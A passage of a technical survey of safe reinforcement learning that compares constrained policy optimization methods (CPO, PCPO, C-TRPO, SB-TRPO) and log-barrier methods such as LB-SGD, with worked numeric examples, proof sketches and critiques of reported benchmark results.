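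Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) makes the same trade for cost. It adds $\tilde J_C(\pi')\le d$ to TRPO's problem and leaves out the safety term $\kappa_C\sqrt{\bar D}$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=1$, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400. Costs between 0 and 1 can't produce a discounted cost return above 100, so the bound doesn't restrict the cost at these settings. Their experiments used $\gamma=0.995$, which raises the permitted overshoot to about 5,600, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. Reducing the permitted overshoot to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$ would require a trust region of about $5\times10^{-9}$, which would again make the steps too small to use.

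The bound measures overshoot from the limit rather than from the previous policy's cost, so small violations can't accumulate from update to update as long as the update problem has a solution.

### How CPO computes a step

Even this relaxed problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore replaces the surrogates by their slopes at the current parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic function. With $g$ and $g_C$ the gradients of the reward and cost returns and $F$ the Fisher information matrix, the step $\Delta$ solves

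$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_C^\top\Delta\le d-J_C(\theta),\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\delta .$$

The solution has the form

$$\Delta=\tfrac1\lambda F^{-1}(g-\nu g_C),$$

where $\nu\ge0$ is a price on cost and $\lambda>0$ a price on moving away from the current policy. The number of prices is the number of limits plus one, so finding them is a small problem even when $\Delta$ has thousands of entries. For a single limit Achiam and colleagues give a closed formula. CPO computes the prices afresh at every update, whereas primal-dual methods carry a dual variable along and adjust it gradually.

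Suppose a policy has two parameters, $F$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.005$, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. Let $g=(3,4)$ and $g_C=(0,10)$. TRPO would take the step $(0.06,\,0.08)$, with a predicted gain in return of 0.5 and a predicted rise in cost of 0.8. If the margin is 0.6, CPO finds $\lambda=37.5$ and $\nu=0.175$ and takes the step $(0.08,\,0.06)$ instead. The predicted gain is then 0.48, and the predicted rise in cost equals the margin, 0.6. If the margin were 0.8 or more, CPO would take the TRPO step, since that step would be within the limit.

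Because of approximation errors the policy can end up above its limit. If it is only slightly above, some step in the trust region may still bring the predicted cost back down, and CPO solves the problem as usual. In the example, no such step exists once the excess is more than 1. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step, the one that reduces predicted cost the most:

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_C^\top F^{-1}g_C}}\;F^{-1}g_C .$$

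Here that is $(0,\,-0.1)$, which lowers the predicted cost by 1.

Three further techniques make this work for large networks. The conjugate gradient method approximates $F^{-1}g$ and $F^{-1}g_C$ without inverting $F$. A line search then shortens the proposed step until sample estimates of the surrogate cost and the divergence satisfy their limits. Finally, cost shaping adds a safety margin by making CPO limit the sum of the real cost and a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few time steps. The added term also gives the agent some warning, since a cost that appears only at the moment of harm provides little to learn from.

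### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called an ant and a simple humanoid. All three were tested in Circle, but only the point mass and the ant were tested in Gather. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers, and each experiment had one cost limit.

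CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit in all five experiments. With the point mass, it brought the cost almost exactly to the limit and held it there. TRPO, which ignores cost, learned policies that exceeded the limits, so the limits did restrict the agents.

The primal-dual comparison method used the same trust region and line search as CPO but adjusted its Lagrange multiplier on the cost gradually. It usually ended with a feasible policy but often overshot the cost limit or overcorrected during training. With the ant in Circle, it was close to feasible until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for the multiplier and reported the better one, so a more careful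 search might have narrowed the gap with CPO.

Fixed penalties did worse than CPO, which found a workable penalty by itself. With the ant in the Circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced policies with high reward but very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

Cost shaping brought the real cost closer to the limit, though CPO was nearly feasible without it. Most of the main comparisons plot the cost as inflated by shaping, which is the cost the algorithm limits. The curves are also averages over five or ten runs. A curve right at the limit shows that CPO meets its target on average, but some of the individual runs may well exceed it.

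### What happens when the gradients are estimates

The overshoot theorem assumes exact gradients, but the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues ran estimated them from samples. Its line search doesn't correct for sampling error, because it checks the proposed step on the same trajectories that produced it. The tests described in the previous section use separate data to avoid this problem.

Achiam and colleagues estimated cost advantages by combining observed costs with a learned value function, and a setting between 0 and 1 determined how much weight later observations got. With the ant and the humanoid, a setting of 1 led them to greatly overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps, so they lowered it to 0.5 after a search. An engineer training a real robot would have to find such a setting without the unsafe runs that revealed the problem.

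Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit with high overshoot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the limit having no influence until the policy is close to it. CPO's theorem allows an overshoot even with infinitely many samples, so their statement that CPO guarantees feasibility in that case is too strong.

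The agent could partly address this objection by adding an error allowance to its cost estimate and aiming for a correspondingly lower limit. By Ni and Kamgarpour's inequality, 10,000 trajectories at $\gamma=0.99$ leave an error of up to about 3 in the cost return at a failure probability of 0.025. That is a large part of a limit of 5 or 10, but more data would reduce it. The gradient estimates would also need an allowance. The overshoot caused by the changed state distribution would remain even with unlimited data. Reducing it requires a smaller trust region, and it shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$.

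Learned cost estimates can also be systematically too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this by keeping a memory of unsafe states and adding a cost for policies likely to return to them. The trust region helps keep this memory relevant, because a new policy close to the old one visits similar states.

### Projecting back to the feasible set

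CPO's recovery steps can be slow because they ignore reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a two-stage method, PCPO. The agent first takes a TRPO step as if there were no cost limit. If the resulting policy breaks the linearized limit, the agent moves to the closest policy that satisfies it.

"Closest" can mean the smallest KL divergence or the shortest distance between parameters. In the two-parameter example, both definitions give the same point. With a margin of 0.6, PCPO goes from $(0.06,\,0.08)$ to $(0.06,\,0.06)$, which satisfies the limit but gains slightly less reward than CPO's step. If the policy starts 1.5 above the limit, CPO's recovery step reduces the excess to 0.5. PCPO moves to $(0.06,\,-0.15)$, which removes all of the excess if the linear prediction holds, but this step is 0.16 long and the trust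 region allows only 0.1.

For a policy that is feasible before the update, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound on worst-case overshoot as for CPO. For a policy that exceeds the limit by $b$, they replace $\delta$ in the bound with $\delta+b^2/(2g_C^\top F^{-1}g_C)$. In the example, an excess of 1.5 makes the bound 1.8 times as large. They assume that the feasible set is convex, which is often false for neural networks. They also treat the KL divergence as symmetric, which is only approximately true for nearby policies.

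Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks. They report 3.5 times less constraint violation than CPO on average and about 15 percent more reward. For the point mass in Circle, PCPO had 66 times less cumulative violation for the same improvement in reward. Projection by parameter distance satisfied the limits better, while projection by KL divergence improved reward more steadily.

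Later experiments by other researchers don't support the gain in reward. In the 2024 comparison by Milosevic and colleagues, PCPO earned less reward than CPO on seven of the eight tasks. On the half-cheetah task, which uses a simulated running robot, PCPO earned 1,228 and CPO earned 2,824.

### Trust regions that leave out unsafe policies

CPO and PCPO use the same trust region whether the policy is far from its limit or right next to it. Milosevic and colleagues changed the measure of distance instead. In their method, C-TRPO, a policy counts as far away if it would use up much of the remaining margin. Let $m=d-J_C(\pi)$ be the margin and $x$ the predicted rise in cost. One version of the trust region is

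$$\bar D+\beta\Big[-\ln\Big(1-\frac{x}{m}\Big)-\frac{x}{m}\Big]\le\delta ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The term grows without bound as $x$ approaches $m$, so no policy predicted to break the limit is inside the trust region. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, an update can use at most about 13 percent of the remaining margin. The policy can therefore get closer and closer to the limit, but its predicted cost never reaches it. Log-barrier methods put a similar term in the objective, which changes the best policy. C-TRPO puts it only in the measure of distance and leaves the objective alone.

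The table compares the methods on the two-parameter example with a margin of 0.6. C-TRPO uses $\beta=1$ and a quadratic approximation of the formula above, since the algorithm computes its steps with that approximation.

| Method | Step | Predicted gain in return | Predicted rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CPO | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PCPO | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
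| C-TRPO | (0.0997, 0.0005) | 0.30 | 0.005 |

C-TRPO moves almost parallel to the cost limit and gives up some reward as a result. As $\beta$ tends to zero, its trust region grows until the update is the same as CPO's.

Milosevic and colleagues prove the "constraint satisfaction throughout training" claimed in their abstract only for an idealized process. Their theorem assumes a continuous flow, in which the parameters change in infinitely small steps along exact gradients, and a policy class that can represent every policy. If such a flow starts at a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible too. For actual updates, they prove a bound like CPO's, with $\delta$ reduced by whatever share of the trust region the added term has used. They leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

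When the policy exceeds its cost limit, the formula no longer applies, and C-TRPO takes steps that only reduce cost. In the experiments, it kept taking these steps until the cost was below 80 percent of the limit, so that the policy didn't resume normal learning right at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 10 million time steps per task. They measured the strong violation during training. The comparison included P3O, a method that subtracts a penalty for predicted excess cost from the objective.

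| Task | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,324 | 251 | 244 | 11 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,142 | 81 | 105 | 228 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 117 | 56 | 186 | 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 | 12,134 |
| Point, reaching goals | 2,532 | 2,674 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
| Racecar, circling | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 | 1,368 |
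| Point, pushing a box | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,626 | 832 |

C-TRPO violated the cost limits less than CPO on six of the eight tasks, though on two of those the difference is small compared with the spread between runs. Its rewards were similar to CPO's. Its violation never reached zero, which safe exploration would require. P3O violated the limits less than C-TRPO on six tasks. On navigation tasks this often came with much lower reward, but with the ant, humanoid and hopper P3O earned about as much as C-TRPO.

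The final policies weren't all feasible either. Assuming the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25, C-TRPO's average final cost exceeded the limit on three tasks and reached 36.8 on the worst.

Still, the new trust region seems to help. C-TRPO without the 80 percent rule violated the cost limits less than CPO with it, so the rule alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers added noise to the cost estimates, violations increased with the noise, as expected for a method whose safety depends on predicted costs.

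### Later versions give up safety during training

C-TRPO requires the same slow computations as TRPO. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) introduced C3PO, a faster version based on PPO, which limits changes in action probabilities by clipping their ratios. C3PO penalizes any update whose predicted rise in cost is more than a fixed fraction of the remaining margin below the cost limit. If the fraction is 1, C3PO is the same as P3O.

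C3PO needs no separate recovery phase because its penalty is defined on both sides of the cost limit, and it allows unsafe policies during training. Milosevic and colleagues designed it for "safe convergence", which only requires the final policy to be feasible, rather than for safe exploration. That is reasonable in a simulator, but it gives up the safety during training that CPO was designed to provide.

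Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the same choice in *SB-TRPO*. They study tasks with a cost limit of zero, where any cost means a catastrophe, and show how CPO can get stuck on them. Suppose the robot in the two-room example earns 1 for entering the second room. The best policy always enters and is never careless. A robot that at first enters one time in ten and is sometimes careless is above the limit, so CPO takes recovery steps. Entering more often would raise the cost, so CPO never makes the robot do so, and the robot's return never exceeds a tenth of the best possible.

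SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75 percent in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. The rest of the step can be used to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost. Their result for the practical version assumes exact gradients and a sufficiently small step.

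They tested the methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with the limit set to zero. These are the results for a point robot that has to reach goals among hazards:

| Method | Share of episodes without any cost | Average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| PCPO | 81% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |

SB-TRPO learned to reach goals, but about a third of its episodes were unsafe. The three older methods were safer but failed at the task. Even with C-TRPO, the safest of the four, about one episode in eight was unsafe after 20 million time steps of training. On another task, where a car drives in a circle, Wagner and colleagues found that CPO and C-TRPO rarely updated the policy in a direction that would raise reward, which suggests they spent much of their time in recovery. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining failures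 partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and they recommend additional safeguards when such a policy is deployed.

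## Log barriers that keep every policy inside the limits

CPO and similar trust-region methods let the policy go right up to its limit, so a small estimation error can put the next policy over it. Log-barrier methods penalize policies near the limit by adding a term to the objective that falls without bound as the margin shrinks. They also keep each step short enough that it can't cross the limit.

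Write $h_i(\theta)=d_i-J_{C_i}(\theta)$ for the margin to limit $i$. With $m$ limits, the agent maximizes

$$B_\eta(\theta)=J(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log h_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta>0$ sets the strength of the barrier.

### A price that rises near the limit

The gradient of this objective divides each cost gradient by its margin:

$$\nabla B_\eta(\theta)=\nabla J(\theta)-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\nabla J_{C_i}(\theta)}{h_i(\theta)} .$$

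The factor $\eta/h_i$ weights the cost, much like the dual variable in a primal-dual method. But it depends only on the current margin, so it rises as soon as the margin shrinks.

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the reward gradient is $(3,4)$ and the cost gradient is $(0,10)$. With $\eta=0.1$:

| Margin | Price on cost | Barrier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | (3, 2.3) |
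| 0.25 | 0.4 | (3, 0) |
| 0.1 | 1 | (3, −6) |

At a margin of 0.6 the agent moves towards the limit, at 0.25 it moves parallel to the limit, and at 0.1 it moves away. A smaller $\eta$ lets the agent get closer before it stops approaching. With $\eta=0.01$, it stops approaching at a margin of 0.025.

The barrier keeps the agent safe only if the steps are small enough, because a long step can jump over it. Overshooting is worse here than with an ordinary penalty. Beyond the limit the margin is negative, which makes the weight on the cost negative too, so the formula rewards cost. At a margin of −0.1, the gradient in the example would be $(3,14)$, which leads further outside the limit.

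### One update of LB-SGD

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called LB-SGD that computes a safe step size from the agent's own data. They designed it for optimization problems in general. Ni and Kamgarpour adapted it to CMDPs, where the agent can only run truncated trajectories from its current policy. Each update goes as follows:

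1. Run $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps with the current policy. Estimate every margin, the reward gradient and every cost gradient from them.
2. Combine the estimates into a barrier gradient, $\hat b=\hat g-\eta\sum_i\hat g_{C_i}/\hat h_i$.
3. If $\|\hat b\|\le\eta/2$, stop and return the current policy.
4. For each limit, compute a cautious margin $\underline h_i=\hat h_i-e_0$, and a cautious slope $\bar\beta_i$, which is the estimated rate at which the cost changes along $\hat b$, taken as positive, plus $e_1$. Here $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the error bounds for values and gradients from earlier.
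5. Compute a local smoothness constant for the barrier:
$$\hat L=L+\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\frac{10\,\eta L}{\underline h_i}+\frac{8\,\eta\,\bar\beta_i^2}{\underline h_i^2}\Big).$$
6. Set the step size to
$$\alpha=\min\Big\{\frac1{\hat L},\;\;\frac{1}{\|\hat b\|}\min_i\frac{\underline h_i}{\sqrt{L\,\underline h_i}+2\bar\beta_i}\Big\}.$$
7. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta+\alpha\hat b$.

The agent repeats this at most $T$ times. The second expression in step 6 keeps the next policy feasible. The first ensures that the update improves the barrier objective, which matters only for convergence.

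### Why a step leaves at least half the margin

Consider a single limit with margin $h$, cost slope $\beta\ge0$ along the step and smoothness constant $L$. The second expression in step 6 restricts the length of the move to

$$x=\frac{h}{\sqrt{Lh}+2\beta}.$$

By the quadratic bound used throughout these proofs, the cost rises by at most $\beta x+\tfrac L2x^2$. Substituting $x$ and writing $a=\sqrt{Lh}$ gives

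$$\beta x+\frac L2x^2=h\cdot\frac{\tfrac12a^2+a\beta+2\beta^2}{a^2+4a\beta+4\beta^2}\;\le\;\frac h2 ,$$

because half the denominator is $\tfrac12a^2+2a\beta+2\beta^2$, which is at least as large as the numerator. The next policy therefore keeps at least half the current margin.

With $L=200$ and a slope of 3, the numbers are:

| Margin | Longest move allowed | Largest possible rise in cost | Half the margin |
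|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/(10 + 6) = 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05/(3.16 + 6) = 0.0055 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The rule is slightly stricter than it needs to be. Solving the quadratic exactly would allow moves of 0.037 and 0.0068.

Earlier log-barrier methods used only a bound on how steep the cost return could be anywhere. A bound of 100 is consistent with $L=200$ when $\gamma=0.9$ and the policy's score and the score's derivative are at most 1 in size. With that bound, the agent has to assume a slope of 100 even where the true slope is 3. At a margin of 0.5, it could then move only 0.0025, about a twelfth as far as if it used the true slope.

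The local smoothness constant in step 5 is necessary because the barrier has no global one. Its curvature grows without bound near a limit. But the move in step 6 keeps every margin at half its current value or more, and within that region the barrier's second derivative along the step is at most

$$L+\frac{2\eta L}{h}+\frac{4\eta\beta'^2}{h^2},$$

where $\beta'$ is the cost slope somewhere along the step. This slope can differ from $\beta$ by at most $Lx$, and $Lx\le\sqrt{Lh}$, so $\beta'^2\le2\beta^2+2Lh$. Substituting this gives the constants 10 and 8.

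In the example with $\eta=0.01$, $\hat L$ is about 243 at a margin of 0.5 and 888 at a margin of 0.05. If the barrier gradient has length 2 at both margins, the agent moves 0.0082 at the first and 0.0023 at the second. Both moves are shorter than the safety rule allows, so the smoothness of the barrier restricts learning here. The safety rule becomes the tighter limit when the gradient is large.

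### Why small margins need so much data

The barrier gradient contains the reciprocal of an estimated margin, and reciprocals of small numbers are very sensitive to error. If the estimate $\hat h$ is off by $e_0$, then

$$\Big|\frac1{\hat h}-\frac1h\Big|=\frac{e_0}{\hat h\,h}\approx\frac{e_0}{h^2}.$$

To keep the resulting error in the barrier gradient below some $\varepsilon$, the agent needs $e_0$ to be at most about $\varepsilon h^2/\eta$, divided by the length of the cost gradient. Since $e_0$ shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$, the batch size has to grow in proportion to

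$$\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2h^4}.$$

When the margin shrinks to a tenth, the agent must estimate its cost return 100 times as precisely, which takes 10,000 times as many trajectories. Confirming that a policy is feasible takes far fewer, since the number needed grows only with the inverse square of the margin.

The barrier estimate is also biased, even if the estimates of the margin and the gradients are not, because the average of a reciprocal differs from the reciprocal of the average. Usmanova and colleagues also warn that the ratio of two noisy estimates often has heavy tails. In their experiments, they replaced any estimated margin below a small positive number with that number, so that the gradient couldn't grow without limit or change sign.

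### Every iterate stays feasible

The safety proof is short:

1. The agent starts from a known policy with positive margins, as the stronger form of Slater's condition requires.
2. At each update, the cautious margin is at most the true margin and the cautious slope is at least the true slope, except with a small probability $\delta$ for each limit.
3. If both bounds hold, the step leaves at least half of each true margin, so the next policy is feasible.
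4. By the union bound over $m$ limits and $T$ updates, every policy is feasible with probability at least $1-mT\delta$.

The proof counts the margin and the slope as one event. Counting them separately gives $1-2mT\delta$, so a careful user would halve $\delta$.

This argument holds for any batch large enough for the error bounds to apply. If the batch is too small for the current margin, the cautious margin is zero or negative, and the agent has to keep its current policy.

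An agent that observes only values, not gradients, must also run perturbed copies of its policy. Usmanova and colleagues place these copies at a fixed distance from the current policy and choose that distance by the same rule as the step size, which keeps the copies feasible too. They rule out normally distributed perturbations because these could occasionally put a copy arbitrarily far from the current policy.

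### Keeping a distance from the limit

If every update halved the margin, the agent would always stay within the limits, but its steps would shrink towards zero and the batches it needed would become too large to collect. The convergence proof therefore requires a positive lower bound on the margins.

With one limit, the bound comes from comparing the sizes of two terms in the barrier gradient. Let $S$ be the maximum gradient length for any return, and suppose the cost gradient has length at least $\ell$ near the limit. At margin $h$, the barrier term has length at least $\eta\ell/h$, while the reward gradient has length at most $S$. Once $h$ is well below $\eta\ell/S$, the barrier term dominates and the update raises the margin. Before $h$ gets that small, one update can at most halve it, so the margin can't fall far below that level.

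Several limits complicate this, because moving away from one can mean moving towards another. Ni and Kamgarpour, following the original proof, track the product of the small margins. They show that once any margin is small enough, the next update doesn't lower this product, so one margin can shrink only if another grows. This gives

$$h_i(\theta_k)\ge c\,\eta\quad\text{for all }i\text{ and }k,\qquad c=\left(\frac{\ell}{4S\left(1+\frac{4m}{3}\right)}\right)^{m},$$

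with probability at least $1-mT\delta$, provided that each batch is large enough.

Because of the exponent $m$, the bound worsens quickly as limits are added. Since $\ell$ can't exceed $S$, the constant $c$ is at most 0.107 for one limit, 0.0046 for two and 0.000125 for three. The batch size needed at the smallest guaranteed margin grows with $1/c^4$, so going from one limit to two multiplies it by about 280,000, even in the best case.

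### The condition that there is always a way back

The proof assumes the extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ). Under this condition, there are positive numbers $\nu$ and $\ell$ such that every feasible policy has some direction in which all the cost returns within $\nu$ of their limits fall at a rate of more than $\ell$. The ordinary MFCQ requires such a direction only for policies exactly on a limit, and it sets no common minimum rate. The barrier strength $\eta$ must be at most $\nu$.

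A narrow corridor between two limits violates the extended condition because, in the middle, both margins are small and every move away from one limit is a move towards the other.

The cost returns of a policy are rarely convex functions of the parameters, but when they are, a safe starting point guarantees the condition, because moving back towards the start lowers every cost that is close to its limit. With a starting margin of 2, a feasible set no more than 10 across and $\nu=0.5$, the rate is at least $(2-0.5)/10=0.15$.

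The condition can fail even when there is only one limit, although both papers say that it then holds automatically. A single limit can't conflict with another, but its cost gradient must still have norm at least $\ell$ wherever the margin is small. A cost return with a flat stretch just below its limit breaks the condition.

Ni and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong with a small optimization problem in two variables, which is not itself a CMDP. In its simplest version, the task is to make $y$ as small as possible subject to

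$$y^3+x\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad y^3-2x\ge0 .$$

The feasible set narrows to a sharp point at $(0,0)$, which is also the best solution. The two limits have opposite gradients there, so no direction leads away from both. The barrier objective is highest at $y=6\eta$ and $x=-54\eta^3$, where the margins are $162\eta^3$ and $324\eta^3$.

Reducing $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 shrinks the smaller margin a thousandfold, from 0.00016 to 0.00000016. The batch formula contains the inverse fourth power of the margin, so this change alone multiplies the number of trajectories by $10^{12}$. Under the extended MFCQ, the corresponding factor would be $10^4$. Replacing the cubes with higher odd powers makes the example worse.

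The agent can remain feasible even without the condition. Every sufficiently accurate update raises the barrier objective, and the return can't rise by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the logarithms can't fall indefinitely. For one limit this gives

$$h(\theta_k)\ge h(\theta_0)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\eta(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

At $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the guaranteed margin is about $4\times10^{-44}$ times the starting margin. The theorem for this case requires batch sizes that grow like $e^{4/\eta}$, so it has no practical use.

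### From a safe policy to a good one

Usmanova and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate KKT point. At an exact KKT point, no small change can raise the return to first order without breaking a limit. Their proof uses $\eta/h_i$ as the Lagrange multiplier for constraint $i$, where $h_i$ is the constraint's margin. The KKT conditions require the gradient of the Lagrangian to be zero and each multiplier times its margin to be zero. With these multipliers, the gradient of the Lagrangian equals the barrier gradient, and each multiplier times its margin equals $\eta$. A policy therefore approximately satisfies both conditions when the barrier gradient and $\eta$ are small.

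To get a small barrier gradient, the agent has to keep raising the barrier objective. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the estimated barrier gradient. Because the step size is at most $1/\hat L$, each update satisfies

$$B_\eta(\theta_{k+1})-B_\eta(\theta_k)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(\|\nabla B_\eta(\theta_k)\|^2-\|\Delta\|^2\big).$$

The batches are large enough that the gradient estimation error satisfies $\|\Delta\|\le\eta/4$. The agent stops when its estimated gradient has norm at most $\eta/2$, so the true gradient then has norm at most $3\eta/4$. Until the agent stops, the true gradient has norm greater than $\eta/4$ and the objective rises.

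A KKT point can still be a poor policy. Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out for CMDPs by assuming relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy and a bounded transfer error. Their proof can be read as the earlier argument for problems without limits, applied to a modified reward from which the agent subtracts each cost at its current price. The gradient of this modified return is exactly the barrier gradient. The best feasible policy might earn more reward than the current policy by using up its margins, but at these prices that can cost it at most $\eta$ per limit. Hence

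$$J^*-J(\theta)\;\le\;m\eta+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\eta}{h_i(\theta)}\Big)+\frac{G}{\mu_F}\|\nabla B_\eta(\theta)\| ,$$

where $J^*$ is now the best return among feasible policies. If the policy class has no transfer error and the barrier gradient is zero, the barrier costs the agent at most $m\eta$ in return. Two limits and $\eta=0.01$ give a loss of at most 0.02.

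The inequality also reduces the number of trajectories needed for learning. In the original analysis, each update raises the barrier objective by an amount of order $\eta^3$, because the step size is of order $\eta$ and the squared gradient is of order $\eta^2$. The agent therefore needs on the order of $1/\eta^3$ updates with $1/\eta^4$ trajectories each, or $1/\eta^7$ trajectories in total. With the inequality, a large gap in return implies a large gradient, so each update shrinks the gap by a constant fraction of order $\eta^2$ until it reaches its final size. Learning then takes about $1/\eta^2$ updates and $1/\eta^6$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for the policy that the algorithm returns, not just for a mixture of iterates.

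The barrier magnifies the transfer error, which is the theorem's weak point. The theorem must cover margins as small as $c\eta$, where the factor in brackets is $1+m/c$. With one limit, this factor is at least 10.3. For $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the middle term is then also at least 10.3, while the return can't exceed 10. The theorem gives no useful bound on the quality of the final policy in this case, although the safety guarantee still holds.

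### The gridworld comparison

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a simulated 6-by-6 grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random other direction. It receives a reward of 1 per step once it reaches the goal cell. Two rectangles in the grid each have their own cost signal, which is 10 for a step into the rectangle. Each discounted cost return must stay at or below 2. The discount factor was 0.7, and the policy was a tabular softmax.

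They compared LB-SGD with two other methods. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), from 2020, also follows the gradient of a log barrier but uses a fixed step size. RPG-PD is the primal-dual method from the 2023 paper on last-iterate convergence, and its theory guarantees only that the final policy is feasible. LB-SGD and IPO used $\eta=0.01$ and 3,000 trajectories per update, and RPG-PD used 800.

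According to the paper, all three methods kept their policies within the limits. IPO and RPG-PD needed their step sizes tuned by hand to do this, since larger steps led to violations. LB-SGD computed its own step size, which is an advantage on a physical system.

With well-tuned step sizes, IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best return. The paper attributes this to LB-SGD's cautious steps. An engineer who can tune IPO in a good simulator might therefore prefer it, even though it has no safety guarantee.

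The comparison with RPG-PD is less clear. After 4,000 updates, RPG-PD's policy was still about 0.5 from the limit, while LB-SGD's was about 0.02 from it. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD needs fewer samples. But at the stated batch sizes, LB-SGD had used 12 million trajectories by then and RPG-PD only 3.2 million, so comparing them after equal numbers of updates doesn't show which needs fewer samples.

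The experiment also can't have used the error bounds from the theorem. With 3,000 trajectories, costs of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound on the error in a cost return is about 1.7. An agent that subtracted this from its estimated margin would have had to stop while its cost return was still far below the limit of 2, but LB-SGD's came within 0.02 of it. The formula in the convergence theorem gives a batch of more than $10^{22}$ trajectories for this grid, even with the most favourable value of $\ell$.

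According to the appendix, any of the three algorithms may occasionally take a bad step and produce an infeasible policy. In that case the researchers returned to an earlier policy, collected more data and took a smaller step. This is a sensible precaution, particularly since the barrier gradient points the wrong way outside the limits, but it applies only after the agent has already run an unsafe policy.

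### Image-based robot control

Usmanova and colleagues tested the method on a much larger problem, Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The agent received images from the robot's camera and had a policy with about 588,400 parameters. They used LAMBDA, an existing method that learns a model of the environment, to estimate returns and gradients from trajectories generated by that model.

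This scale rules out safe Bayesian optimization, the main alternative for keeping every trial feasible when the limits are unknown. It fits a statistical model to all past measurements and can find the global optimum, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of parameters. On a synthetic problem with 20 parameters, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Bayesian method designed for higher dimensions, took 1,038 seconds. LineBO searches along one direction at a time and can get stuck near a limit, where few directions are both safe and useful.

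To obtain a safe starting policy, the researchers first trained each robot on an easier task with a larger goal area. They then shrank the goal and continued training, with five runs for each of three robots. With LB-SGD, the robots stayed within their cost limit after the change. With an augmented Lagrangian, which gradually adjusts the penalty on cost, costs rose rapidly for all three robots because the penalty had to adapt to the new task. LB-SGD's final policies earned slightly less reward. CPO, trained separately on each task, exceeded the limit on both tasks with every robot.

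The researchers acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover this experiment. The learned model biases the estimates, and the tail bounds that the step-size rule relies on aren't guaranteed to hold. Even if the proof did apply, it wouldn't cover the first stage of training, when the robot acquired the safe policy that LB-SGD needs to start.

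## Primal-dual and switching methods: limits met on average or at the end

A log barrier sets the penalty weight on the constraint from the current policy's margin below the limit, so it works only if the starting policy has such a margin. Primal-dual methods can start from any policy because the agent finds the right weight by trial and error, but it may run policies that break the limit while it searches. Most theorems about these methods therefore concern whether the limit is met on average over the run or by the final policy.

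### A price that adds up past violations

Primal-dual methods combine return and cost in one number, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

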